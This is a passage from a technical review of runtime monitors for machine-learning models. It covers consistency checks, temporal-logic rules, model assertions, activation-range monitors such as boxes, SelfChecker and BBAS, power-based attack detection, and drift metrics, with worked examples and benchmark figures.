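| Decision | Input | Label | Earlier inputs within 0.1 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.50) | First class | None | No |
| 2 | (0.85, 0.65) | Second class | None | No |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.58) | First class | Both | Yes, because decision 2 has a different label |

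With each alarm, the monitor lists the earlier decisions that conflict with the new one, so that a person can examine them.

A verifier with ε = 0.1 would have raised an alarm at decision 2, because that prediction is stable only up to ε = 0.025. The run monitor could raise an alarm only after a nearby input arrived, and it would have raised none if the third input had been (1.00, 0.55). Gupta and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a weakness that no actual input exposes does no harm. The run monitor also avoids many of the alarms that verifiers raise on correct predictions near a boundary.

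An alarm is useful because it identifies two real decisions that conflict. It also proves that the model is not robust for all possible pairs of inputs, but that is true of almost any useful classifier, because its answer has to change somewhere.

### How Clemont searches for neighbours

For each new decision, the monitor must find every earlier input within ε whose output is too far from the new output. Gupta and colleagues reduce this to the standard problem of fixed-radius nearest neighbour search. They define the distance between two decisions as the distance between their inputs if the outputs are too far apart, and as infinite otherwise. Under this distance, every earlier decision within ε of the new one is a violation.

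Their tool, Clemont, offers several ways to search.

| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Compares the new input with every earlier one | Work grows with the length of the run and the number of dimensions |
| k-d tree | Repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two, so that it can skip distant regions | Loses its advantage when inputs have many dimensions |
| Sorting (SNN) | Gives each input a single number and skips inputs whose numbers differ by more than ε | Does not support distance measured by the largest single change |
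| Binary decision diagrams | Divides each feature into intervals of width ε and looks for earlier inputs in the same or adjacent intervals | Supports only distance measured by the largest single change |

The k-d tree and the sorting method each use an index that takes too long to rebuild after every input. Clemont therefore keeps recent inputs in a buffer, searches the buffer by brute force, and rebuilds the index only when the buffer is full. It can also run searches in parallel if the distance between two images is defined as the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. Two images are then within ε of each other only if every pair of corresponding numbers is, so 16 searches can each compare a sixteenth of the numbers. Clemont keeps only the earlier images that all 16 searches find.

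For each of three image collections, Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robustness to attacks. They ran each model on 10,000 or 20,000 images, including some they had altered to fool it. The times below are for the k-d tree.

| Images | ε | Violations, worst model | Violations, best model | Time per image, one search | Time per image, 16 parallel searches |
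|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 19.6% | 0.006 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 0.032 seconds | 0.010 seconds |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.7% | 18.6% | 37.7 seconds | 0.62 seconds |

The paper lists the first violation rate as 0.948 under a percent sign, but the values only make sense as fractions, because attacks defeat an undefended classifier almost every time. They also appear to be fractions of the altered images rather than of the whole run, since an alarm comes only with the second image of a pair. The two CIFAR-100 models have similar rates because even the worse one came from research on training models to resist attacks. All three of the best models still violated the requirement for a fifth to a third of the altered images.

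Brute force was faster than the other methods in all these benchmarks, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the short runs. A verifier would have difficulty with both the largest model, which had 366 million parameters and classified small CIFAR-10 photographs, and the model with the largest inputs, an ImageNet model with 198 million parameters that took about 150,500 numbers per input.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. The CIFAR tests ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the k-d tree needed 65 to 75 gigabytes for only 10,000 ImageNet images. A service that receives a million such images a day would have to discard old ones, and the monitor would then miss any violation involving them. Inputs made up of fewer numbers are much easier to store. Gupta and colleagues also ran Clemont on 10.5 million physics records, using 12 or 24 numbers from each. Binary decision diagrams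 were fastest with 12 numbers and a large ε, while brute force and sorting did reasonably well throughout.

### What the consistency check misses

The monitor's main limitation is that it needs an earlier input close to the new one. In the benchmark, it had both the original photographs and the altered versions. A real attacker can send the altered version alone, and if the original never reached the system, the monitor has nothing to compare it with. The monitor is better suited to detecting attacks that repeatedly query the deployed model. HopSkipJump, for example, tries inputs on both sides of the boundary between two classes, so it produces many close pairs with different labels. The deployed model receives no such pairs from an attacker who prepares the alteration on a similar model elsewhere.

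The alarm also does not show which of the two outputs was wrong. Both may be right if the inputs lie on opposite sides of a real boundary between classes. If the model gives the same wrong answer to both inputs, it still satisfies the requirement.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Fog or frost changes many pixels by a large amount, so Gupta and colleagues also measured distance with DINOv2, a network that represents each image's content as 384 numbers. In most cases, heavier corruption led to fewer violations. The researchers suspect that the corrupted images were more than ε from the originals, so the requirement no longer applied to those pairs. A team that tracked only the number of alarms could conclude that its model handles thick fog better than thin fog.

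### Rules about order and time

Other requirements concern timing. For example, a car may have to start braking within half a second of detecting a pedestrian. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) mentions three versions. Linear temporal logic describes the order of events, metric temporal logic adds time limits, and signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities such as speed or distance.

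A program then translates the formula into a monitor, typically a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events arrive. Montanari (2024) explains that for some rules, a finite part of the run is enough to prove a violation. "The program never freezes" is such a rule, because a single freeze violates it. No finite part of a run can prove a violation of "the program eventually finishes", because the program could still finish later. The same is true of "the car eventually brakes", but adding a deadline of half a second lets a monitor detect a violation.

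Signal temporal logic can also measure how close the system came to breaking a rule. Suppose the rule is

always (distance ≥ 5 metres)

and the readings so far are 9, 7 and 6 metres. They exceed the limit by 4, 2 and 1 metres. "Always" takes the smallest of these values, so the run satisfies the rule with a margin of 1 metre. If the next reading is 4 metres, the margin becomes −1 and the monitor reports a violation. ("Eventually" takes the largest value instead, because one good moment is enough.) The margin can give an early warning, since engineers can set an alarm at 2 metres instead of waiting for it to reach zero.

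Researchers in this field call the margin "robustness", but it measures how far the system's behaviour was from breaking a rule, not how well a model keeps performing when its inputs change. A car on an empty road has a large margin even if a small sticker could make its pedestrian detector fail.

The margin is only as accurate as the readings. If a distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a metre, a reading of 6 metres leaves roughly a 2 percent chance that the true distance is below 5 metres. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically report whether the system violated a constraint, but not the probability of failure. Probabilistic signal temporal logic allows rules such as "the probability that the distance is at least 5 metres must stay above 99 percent". The 6-metre reading would break this rule. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026),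 in *AI Application Operations*, base the highest maturity level of monitoring in their guide for organisations on this logic, so they do not expect most teams to start with it.

The source of the readings matters even more. If a radar measures the distance, the rule provides an independent check on a car that steers by camera. But if the distance comes from the camera model, a pedestrian the model misses has no recorded distance, so the rule counts as satisfied. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because safety rules often involve quantities that nobody can observe directly while the system runs.

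Even a short rule can contain mistakes. Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simplified monitor for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. The monitor treats readings of 300 or more as sensor errors and replaces them with the last reading below 300. It raises an alarm if the resulting value is above 120 or below 60. But if a patient's glucose really rose from 112 to 320 between two readings and stayed there, the monitor would keep repeating 112 and raise no alarm.

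Finkbeiner and colleagues use "robustness" in another sense, for the monitor itself. They want small errors in the readings to cause only small changes in the values it calculates. This filter is not robust near 300, although they describe it as robust. After a reading of 112, the filter outputs 299 if the new reading is 299, but 112 if the new reading is 301. They propose using a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to automatically find the largest change that a small error can cause. This is feasible for a monitor because it is much simpler than the system it watches.

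### Model assertions

Many useful checks are easier to write as ordinary code than in temporal logic. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) call checks written this way model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is, or zero if it finds none. It can log the problem or trigger a response, such as switching off an autopilot.

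Their best-known example is flicker, where a program that finds cars in video draws a box around a car in one frame, loses it in the next, and then finds it again. Real cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second, so at least one of the outputs is probably wrong. Kang and colleagues noticed this problem when they used models trained on still images to process video. They note that similar errors were involved in a fatal crash of a self-driving car.

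Another assertion compares the objects detected by a camera model with those detected by a model that uses LIDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. It counts the objects that only the LIDAR model detects. The published example does not count objects that only the camera model detects, but a complete version would.

| Assertion | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A car must not vanish briefly between video frames | Short gaps in detection | A car that the model misses in every frame |
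| Each LIDAR object must overlap a camera object | Objects the camera model misses, or false ones from the LIDAR | Objects that both models miss |
| A face in the same place during one TV scene must keep its identity | Sudden changes of name, gender or hair colour | The same wrong name throughout the scene |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis must not switch back and forth rapidly | Unstable diagnoses | A steady wrong diagnosis |

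The heart-rhythm assertion comes from a medical guideline that requires at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A diagnosis that changes every few seconds must therefore be wrong at least some of the time.

Kang and colleagues tested assertions on TV news, self-driving cars, video analysis and heart recordings. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88 and 100 percent of their alarms were real errors. The assertions don't use the model's confidence, and they often found errors that the model made with some of its highest confidence. A monitor that flags low confidence would have missed these errors.

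These are excellent results for such simple checks, but they measure only precision, the share of alarms that are real. If an assertion raises 100 alarms and 88 are real, its precision is 88 percent whether the model made 100 errors or 10,000. Its detection rate would be 88 percent in the first case and less than 1 percent in the second.

The alarms can also help improve the model. When Kang and colleagues used them to choose which examples people should label, they needed up to 40 percent fewer labels than with a method based on the model's uncertainty. Sometimes a program can supply the label instead of a person. If the model misses a car in one frame, the program can estimate the car's position from the frames before and after, and the model can train on that estimate. These corrections improved model quality by up to 46 percent relative to the original model.

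Timing limits what an assertion can prevent. The flicker assertion can identify a brief gap only once the car reappears, because until then the car may have left the scene. Cheng and colleagues warn that in a system that processes ten frames a second, a long delay between an error and its detection may leave too little distance to brake. At that rate, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 1.4 metres per frame, or about 7 metres while a rule waits five frames to avoid false alarms.

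### Rules on operating conditions

Engineers can also check whether the model is working in the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain. For a self-driving car, these might be daylight, speeds below 60 kilometres an hour, and no heavy rain. If any of these conditions is not met, the model may still answer correctly, but its test results no longer support relying on it. The car can then slow down or hand control to the driver before any error occurs.

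Separate instruments, such as a speedometer and a rain sensor, can measure many of these conditions, so an altered camera image does not affect the check. For the same reason, the check will not detect an attack in good weather.

Listing the conditions is the hard part. Cheng and colleagues observe that developers often define the domain incompletely and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected. For example, if all the training images came from countries that drive on the right, developers may not think to write that down. *CUBICS* adds that it can be uncertain whether a condition holds. The claim that a sign classifier stays above 90 percent accuracy "in moderate snow" needs a measurable definition of moderate snow, and even then a sensor can measure the snow incorrectly.

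Some researchers write contracts that combine operating conditions with requirements on outputs. For example, a contract might require a pedestrian detector to find every pedestrian within 30 metres, provided that it is daytime and the camera is clean. If either condition fails, the rest of the system must not rely on the detector. Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes a project that used contracts to connect the safety requirements of a whole vehicle with what each component guarantees. Runtime monitors checked the contracts and triggered countermeasures, both in simulated copies of vehicles and in real ones. Checking for daylight is easy, but checking whether the detector found every pedestrian raises the same problem as before, because the system has no list of the pedestrians who were there.

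### Checking an update in shadow mode

Developers can check an updated model against any of these rules before it replaces the current one. *Transfer Assurance* points out that even small changes to the training data can affect a model unpredictably, so under current practice a retrained model needs a completely new safety assessment. Guissouma, Zink and Sax (2023), in *Continuous Safety Assessment of Updated Supervised Learning Models in Shadow Mode*, assess updated models in shadow mode, before anyone acts on their outputs.

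A specification is particularly helpful for comparing an old model with a new one. When the two disagree, their predictions alone don't show which is right. If only the new model's output breaks a rule, the new model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose both models process the same 1,000 hours of driving video, and the old one breaks the flicker rule 400 times and the new one 250 times. The video was the same, so a difference in traffic or weather can't explain the improvement. Engineers should still examine the cases where only the new model broke the rule.

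Rare violations take much longer to rule out. If the new model runs for 1,000 hours without breaking a rule, and violations occur independently at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as one in about 330 hours at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a violation. A manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road can collect that many hours in a day or two, but a hospital with one scanner would need years.

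Shadow mode also can't test rules about the consequences of a model's decisions. The old model is still driving, so a rule that the car must stay 5 metres from obstacles tests the old model's decisions. If the new model had been driving and had braked earlier, every later video frame would have been different. Shadow mode can still test rules about the outputs themselves, such as the flicker rule. For rules about consequences, developers need simulations or supervised trials. Much of the work on temporal logic uses simulators partly for this reason. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes the case of a cruise control system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, which researchers monitored with signal temporal logic in a driving simulator.

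### Can partial rules be enough?

A common objection to formal specifications is that people use machine learning precisely because they can't specify the task. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) notes that it is very hard to define correctness for vision from first principles, so developers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification.

Defenders accept this but reply that a rule can expose errors without defining the task. Cheng and colleagues list four errors an object detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that is not there, giving an object the wrong class, and giving it the wrong size. A monitor can't check for these directly without knowing what was in the scene, but it can check indirectly by using a second sensor, applying knowledge of the subject (such as the laws of motion), or comparing outputs over time. A pedestrian can't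 move 30 metres in a tenth of a second, so a detector that reports such a jump has made an error somewhere, even though no one has defined "pedestrian".

The results with model assertions support this reply, because simple rules found real errors in four applications with few false alarms. The review by Naveed and colleagues lists only one robustness study under formal specifications, since it classifies the work on model assertions as anomaly detection. The results suggest that formal specifications are more widely useful than that single study implies.

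The safety that such rules provide is harder to judge, because they may catch only a small share of errors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that formal specifications are usually incomplete and may cover only some important safety requirements. Kang and colleagues wrote their assertions for systematic errors that they or other users had already noticed. A new kind of failure raises an alarm only if it breaks an existing rule. As part of the AutoDevSafeOps project, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) worked on ways to measure how complete a specification for an AI function is, but no measure can include failures that nobody has thought of.

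Attackers can exploit these gaps. If a sticker makes a car misread a speed-limit sign in the same way in every frame, a rule against flicker won't catch the error. A rule that compares the sign with a digital map could catch it, but only if somebody thought to write one. An attacker who knows the rules can also search for alterations that satisfy all of them. Kang and colleagues tested their assertions on ordinary errors, so their results do not show how well such rules would withstand a deliberate attack.

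## Distribution metrics for one input: distance from the training data

A distribution metric measures how far a new input is from the training data, so, unlike a rule, it doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular kind of failure. The metrics in this section apply to single inputs, not batches.

### Measuring distance inside the network

Comparing a new input with the training inputs number by number works poorly for images. Moving the camera slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the content, while two photographs of different objects against the same sky may differ in only a few pixels. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, doubt that a distance between raw inputs can capture similarity, since the inputs are so complex that engineers need a network to extract their features.

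Many monitors therefore compare activations, on the assumption that layers near the output produce similar activations for inputs of the same class and different ones for inputs of different classes (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*).

This kind of metric is built for one network. Engineers choose which layers to watch, how to summarise the training activations, and how much deviation to allow. If they retrain the network, its neurons may respond to different features, so they have to rebuild the metric. They also need access to the network's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

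### Boxes around familiar activations

Henzinger and colleagues summarise the training data by the range of each neuron's activations. They run the network on its training examples and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each class, they store the lowest and highest activation of each neuron in the watched layer. The ranges for a class form a box with one dimension per neuron. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if any activation is outside its range for the predicted class.

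Suppose three training examples of one class produce the activations (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 2.4) and (0.9, 2.1). The box runs from 0.9 to 1.2 for the first neuron and from 2.0 to 2.4 for the second. A new input with activations (1.1, 3.0) raises an alarm because 3.0 is above 2.4. An input with activations (0.9, 2.4) raises no alarm, even though no training example had such a low first activation together with such a high second one.

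Real layers allow far more such combinations. A box for 40 neurons has more than a trillion corners, and 60,000 training images can be close to only a tiny fraction of them.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of a dataset's classes and then ran it on all of them. For example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 misclassifies every 7, so an alarm on a 7 is always correct. For comparison, they rejected predictions with a confidence below 90 or 99 percent. This worked poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes, because it often assigned extremely high confidence to unfamiliar images too. Checking the boxes took less than a millisecond per image.

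The boxes were too tight for the traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the researchers enlarged the boxes by 10 percent. On the digits, with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent removed all the false alarms. The researchers found that figure using the test images, so new images might still cause false alarms.

Henzinger and colleagues also show that once the boxes contain every activation that familiar inputs can produce, every alarm is genuine. Nobody can confirm that real boxes have reached that point. The researchers simulated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes. This was certain to remove the false alarms, since a box always accepts the data used to build it. The larger boxes often detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before, which is the more informative result.

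Boxes can also make a formal proof easier. Cheng and colleagues describe a scheme in which a verifier proves that a network's last layers produce no dangerous output for any activations inside the box. This avoids analysing the image and the early layers, which are the hardest parts to analyse. The proof holds only while the activations stay inside the box, which the monitor checks during operation.

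### Clusters and finer boxes

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by grouping nearby points into clusters and drawing a separate box around each cluster. The points (1.0, 2.0) and (0.9, 2.1) form one cluster, with a box from 0.9 to 1.0 and from 2.0 to 2.1. The remaining point, (1.2, 2.4), gets its own box with no width. The input (0.9, 2.4) is outside both boxes and now raises an alarm, but so does (1.1, 2.2), which lies halfway between two training points. Smaller boxes catch more unusual combinations but also cause more false alarms.

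The best number of clusters is therefore hard to choose. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, offer a measure to guide the choice. They divide the original box into equal cells and calculate coverage, the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, a box around five points has 25 cells, and the boxes for two clusters touch four and three of them. The coverage is 7/25, or 28 percent, so clustering has removed most of the empty space. The calculation uses only the training data, so a team can do it before collecting any unfamiliar inputs to test.

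Wu and colleagues also build boxes from the examples that the network misclassifies. Their monitor accepts an input if its activations fall only in a box of correct decisions, reports "uncertain" if they also fall in a box of incorrect decisions, and rejects all other inputs. If many results are uncertain, either the boxes are too large or the activations in that layer are similar for correct and incorrect decisions.

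Octagons are another way to remove empty corners. They add limits on the sum and difference of every pair of activations. In the three training examples, the second activation exceeds the first by 1.0 to 1.2. The octagon correctly raises an alarm for (0.9, 2.4), where the difference is 1.5, and correctly passes (1.1, 2.2). However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. When Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons on one layer of a digit classifier, the computation took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes on four layers. The boxes on four layers also detected more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer false alarms.

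### A score instead of a verdict

A box gives the same alarm whether one neuron is slightly out of range or a hundred are far outside. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace this verdict with a score:

score = the smallest number of values outside any one box of the class

With the single box from the example, (1.1, 3.0) scores 1 and (1.3, 2.5) scores 2. An alternative version adds up how far the values are outside the box and gives 0.6 and 0.2, which reverses the order. If the network is unsure of the class, the method calculates a score for each class and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to that class.

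The method, called BBAS, also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A single filter can produce thousands of activations, and they shift whenever the object moves. For each filter, BBAS keeps only the lowest activation, the highest activation, and the share of positions where the activation is positive.

The table shows how the choice of layers affected the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. "Very different" images include digits and textures, while "similar" images are small photographs of other objects.

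| Layers watched | CIFAR-10, very different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-100, very different | CIFAR-100, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Plus two convolutional layers | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| Plus four convolutional layers | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.762 |

Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures. These features help distinguish a digit from a photograph but are much less useful for telling one kind of photograph from another. On CIFAR-100, monitoring more layers made the method worse at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, so the best choice of layers depends on which unfamiliar inputs a team expects.

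Yahiaoui and colleagues also varied the number of clusters. More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced the detection of similar images on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many examples per class. This fits the worked example, where a box around a single point rejected an ordinary input.

### Ranges based on averages

The limits of a box depend on the most extreme training examples, so one mislabelled photograph can stretch it considerably. In 2021, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues proposed using each neuron's average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ instead. As Cheng and colleagues describe the method, an activation vᵢ is normal if

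μᵢ − κσᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ μᵢ + κσᵢ

and the monitor raises an alarm if more than α neurons are outside their ranges. Engineers choose both κ and α.

The tolerance α matters because a layer has many neurons. If activations follow a normal distribution, a neuron is outside three standard deviations only 0.27 percent of the time. But with 100 independent neurons, at least one would be outside for about 24 percent of familiar inputs. Allowing up to two such neurons before raising an alarm reduces the false alarm rate to about 0.3 percent.

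Real activations are not independent and may not be normally distributed. After ReLU, for example, many of them are exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at most 11 percent of values are more than three standard deviations from the average. Lowering that bound to 0.27 percent, the figure for a normal distribution, would require a range of about 19 standard deviations on each side, and a monitor with a range that wide would hardly ever raise an alarm.

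Separate ranges also overlook combinations, just as a box does. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of which activations tend to rise together:

D = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Here v is the list of activations, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is a table of how much each pair of activations varies together. The table below shows the results of all these methods on the worked example, with no violations allowed for the separate ranges. Three training points are far too few for a real monitor, but they show how the methods differ.

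| Method | (1.1, 3.0) | (0.9, 2.4) | (1.1, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two boxes after clustering | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Octagon | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Separate ranges, κ = 3 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Mahalanobis distance above 3 | Alarm (8.2) | Alarm (4.3) | No alarm (0.7) |

The Mahalanobis distance does well here because the points lie close to a line. Yahiaoui and colleagues warn that it assumes each class forms a single oval cloud, similar in shape to those of the other classes, which may not be true in deep networks. They also note that earlier evaluations found cases where it failed.

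*Monitizer* (2024), which automates the design and evaluation of such monitors, lists a later paper by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues on object detection. Object detectors pose an extra problem because one photograph can contain a familiar car and an unfamiliar animal, and a single verdict for the whole image would not show which detection to distrust. If the detector misses the animal, there is no detection to check.

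### SelfChecker: asking each layer for its own answer

SelfChecker, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2021, finds the class whose training activations are most like the input's at each layer and compares these classes with the network's final answer. They built on earlier evidence that a network's middle layers sometimes indicate the right class before the last layers change it to a wrong one. They also had reason to distrust confidence scores, because 63 percent of the wrong predictions in one of their classifiers had a confidence above 80 percent.

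The system first estimates how common different activations are for each class, using kernel density estimation. This method places a small bell curve on every training value and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1 / (m·h)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here m is the number of training values xᵢ, K is the bell curve, and h sets its width. Suppose a layer has one neuron, h is 0.2, and the training activations are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 for class A and 2.0 and 2.2 for class B. For a new activation of 1.4, the density is about 0.52 for A and 0.01 for B, so the layer's answer is A.

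SelfChecker then takes a majority vote across the layers. In one example, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The activations in its three layers most resembled those of a 1, a 6 and a 6, so the majority differed from the network's answer and SelfChecker raised an alarm. Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker uses labelled validation data to select the best combination of layers for each predicted class. A network with 20 layers has more than a million combinations. A second vote, which uses its own selection of layers, can cancel an alarm or add one.

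Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten pairings of a network and an image dataset. On average, it detected 60.56 percent of the wrong predictions and raised false alarms on 2.04 percent of the correct ones. The rates differed widely between pairings, as these three results show. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Error rate without an alarm |
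|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, handwritten digits | 99.36% | 62.50% | 0.23% | 64% | 0.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.17% | 49.30% | 1.16% | 78% | 4.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 66.79% | 84.22% | 6.57% | 86% | 7.7% |

These are useful alarms, but a prediction that passes the check can still be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the error rate is 4.2 percent among the predictions the check accepts, compared with 7.8 percent without the check.

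The voting method can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because a layer always supports some class, even when the input is far from all of them. In the two-class example, an activation of 10 has a density of practically zero for both classes, but the density for B is still higher, so the layer supports B. If the network also predicts B, SelfChecker raises no alarm. Xiao and colleagues designed the 2021 version for inputs that resemble the training data, so a team would need another monitor for unfamiliar ones.

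*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher average detection rate of 63.10 percent for an extended version, and a higher false alarm rate of 5.77 percent. The difference comes entirely from two added test cases, since the other ten results are unchanged. One added network was right only 44 percent of the time, and the monitor raised an alarm on 48 percent of that network's correct predictions.

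The main addition in the 2022 version is a way to reclassify inputs that raise an alarm. A GAN, a network trained to generate realistic images, searches for an image that closely resembles the suspicious input but also fits the training data. The original classifier then labels that image instead. On test sets that included attacks, this raised average accuracy from 48.68 to 69.57 percent. Replacing every input, even those that raised no alarm, gave only 55.27 percent, because the generated images lose details that the classifier needs.

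### Monitors that ignore small changes

A slight change in lighting can push an activation just outside its box. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem on a laboratory race track, where a monitor raised alarms when nothing unusual was happening. Enlarging the boxes with extra validation data did not solve the problem.

Cheng enlarges the boxes using the same interval calculations that verifiers use. For each training input, the program calculates the range that every watched neuron could reach if each number in the input changed by up to Δ. The box must contain all of these ranges. In the two-neuron network from the verification example, both neurons output 0.5 for the input (1.0, 0.5), so an ordinary box around this one input contains only the point (0.5, 0.5). With Δ = 0.1, the box covers 0.3 to 0.7 for each neuron. The slightly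 different input (1.05, 0.45) produces 0.6 and 0.5, which raises an alarm with the ordinary box but not with the enlarged one.

This guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm, no training input is within Δ of the new input. On the race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, although Cheng gives no figures for this and calls the evaluation preliminary. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, the improvement means a false alarm about every 80 seconds instead of every 16, which is still too often for a car that brakes at every alarm.

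The guarantee also covers adversarial changes within Δ, so an attacker who starts from a training image and stays within that limit can be certain that the monitor will raise no alarm. Separate boxes for each class would remove this certainty, because a successful attack changes which box the monitor uses. But they would also weaken the protection against false alarms near the boundary between two classes.

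### AdvScan: signs of an attack in a chip's power use

All the monitors described so far need to read activations, which a supplier may keep secret. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) instead measures the power a small chip uses while it runs the network. Different activations cause different activity in the chip, which slightly changes the supply voltage.

Before deployment, the method records power use while the network's last layer processes about a hundred ordinary inputs of each class. It filters out electrical noise, picks one recording for each class as a template, and calculates how closely the others correlate with it. In use, it compares each new recording with the template for the predicted class. A statistical test then gives the probability of such a difference arising by chance, and the monitor raises an alarm if this is below 1 in 100,000.

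Paul and Zuzak tested two microcontrollers with three small networks that recognise digits, photographs or spoken words. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and three versions of C&W. Out of 318,400 inputs, the monitor missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. On the chip, a prediction took about 2.6 milliseconds with the check and just under 1 millisecond without it.

The published formula does not fit these results. It divides the difference between the new correlation and the average by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n ordinary correlations. That scale is correct for an average of n recordings, but the new correlation comes from a single recording and varies by about s. With 100 ordinary recordings, the formula would raise an alarm on roughly 64 percent of ordinary inputs. Since there were no false alarms, the program probably used a different calculation, which anyone reproducing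 the method would need to know.

The test against an informed attacker was also weak. The attacker started with a strong alteration and reduced it until the monitor stopped raising alarms, by which time the network classified the input correctly again. (The paper gives the number of trials as both 20,500 and 500.) A more capable attacker would search for an alteration that causes a mistake while keeping power use close to normal. Paul and Zuzak also note that operators can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it, since ageing hardware or a changed model can also alter power use. They recommend recalibrating the monitor periodically.

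### When unusual activations and errors come apart

These monitors treat unusual activations as a sign of a likely error, though the classifier is often right despite them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) tests a monitor that records which neurons are on or off and raises an alarm if the pattern differs too much from every pattern in the training data. On ordinary traffic signs, it raised an alarm for 4.58 percent of the inputs, and the classifier was wrong in 54.54 percent of those cases. Out of 10,000 signs, that is about 458 alarms, 250 for errors and 208 for unusual signs that the classifier read correctly. A useful classifier would have a far lower error rate overall, so an alarm does indicate that an error is more likely. Still, a system that rejected all these signs would discard almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

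These monitors can also miss adversarial inputs. Xiao and colleagues tested the 2022 version of SelfChecker against four attack methods on three image collections, counting the classifier's ordinary mistakes as attacks too. It detected 70.09 percent on average, but only 39.83 percent for PGD attacks on handwritten digits, even though the attacks did not target the monitor. In the other 60 percent of cases, the layers' results did not contradict the wrong answer strongly enough to raise an alarm. As with other monitors, an attacker who knows how a box monitor works can search for alterations that pass it, and the empty corners of the box make this easier.

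Some unfamiliar inputs also produce familiar activations without any attack. The classifier that learned to recognise cows by the grass around them may produce the same activations for a horse in a pasture as for a cow, because it ignores the features that distinguish the two animals. The difference is visible in the pixels but is lost before the layer that the monitor measures. Monitoring earlier layers can recover some of this information, as it did for BBAS with very different images. But a horse and a cow in the same field share most of their colours and textures, so the early layers may not separate them either.

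## Distribution metrics for a stream of inputs: detecting change that does harm

Some changes show up only across many inputs. A week with far more older customers than usual may be a reason to distrust a shop's model, even though one 70-year-old customer is not. A monitor can detect such a change without labels by comparing a recent batch of inputs with reference data, usually from training or from a period when the model worked well.

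The reference can stay fixed or move with the stream. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) uses both designs. A moving reference, where each batch is compared with the one before it, helps locate sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because consecutive batches look much alike. A fixed reference catches slow changes but keeps triggering alarms about a change that engineers have already examined and accepted.

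### Measuring the difference between two batches

Suppose the shop has these figures for its customers' ages.

| Age | Reference | This week | Gap in cumulative share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
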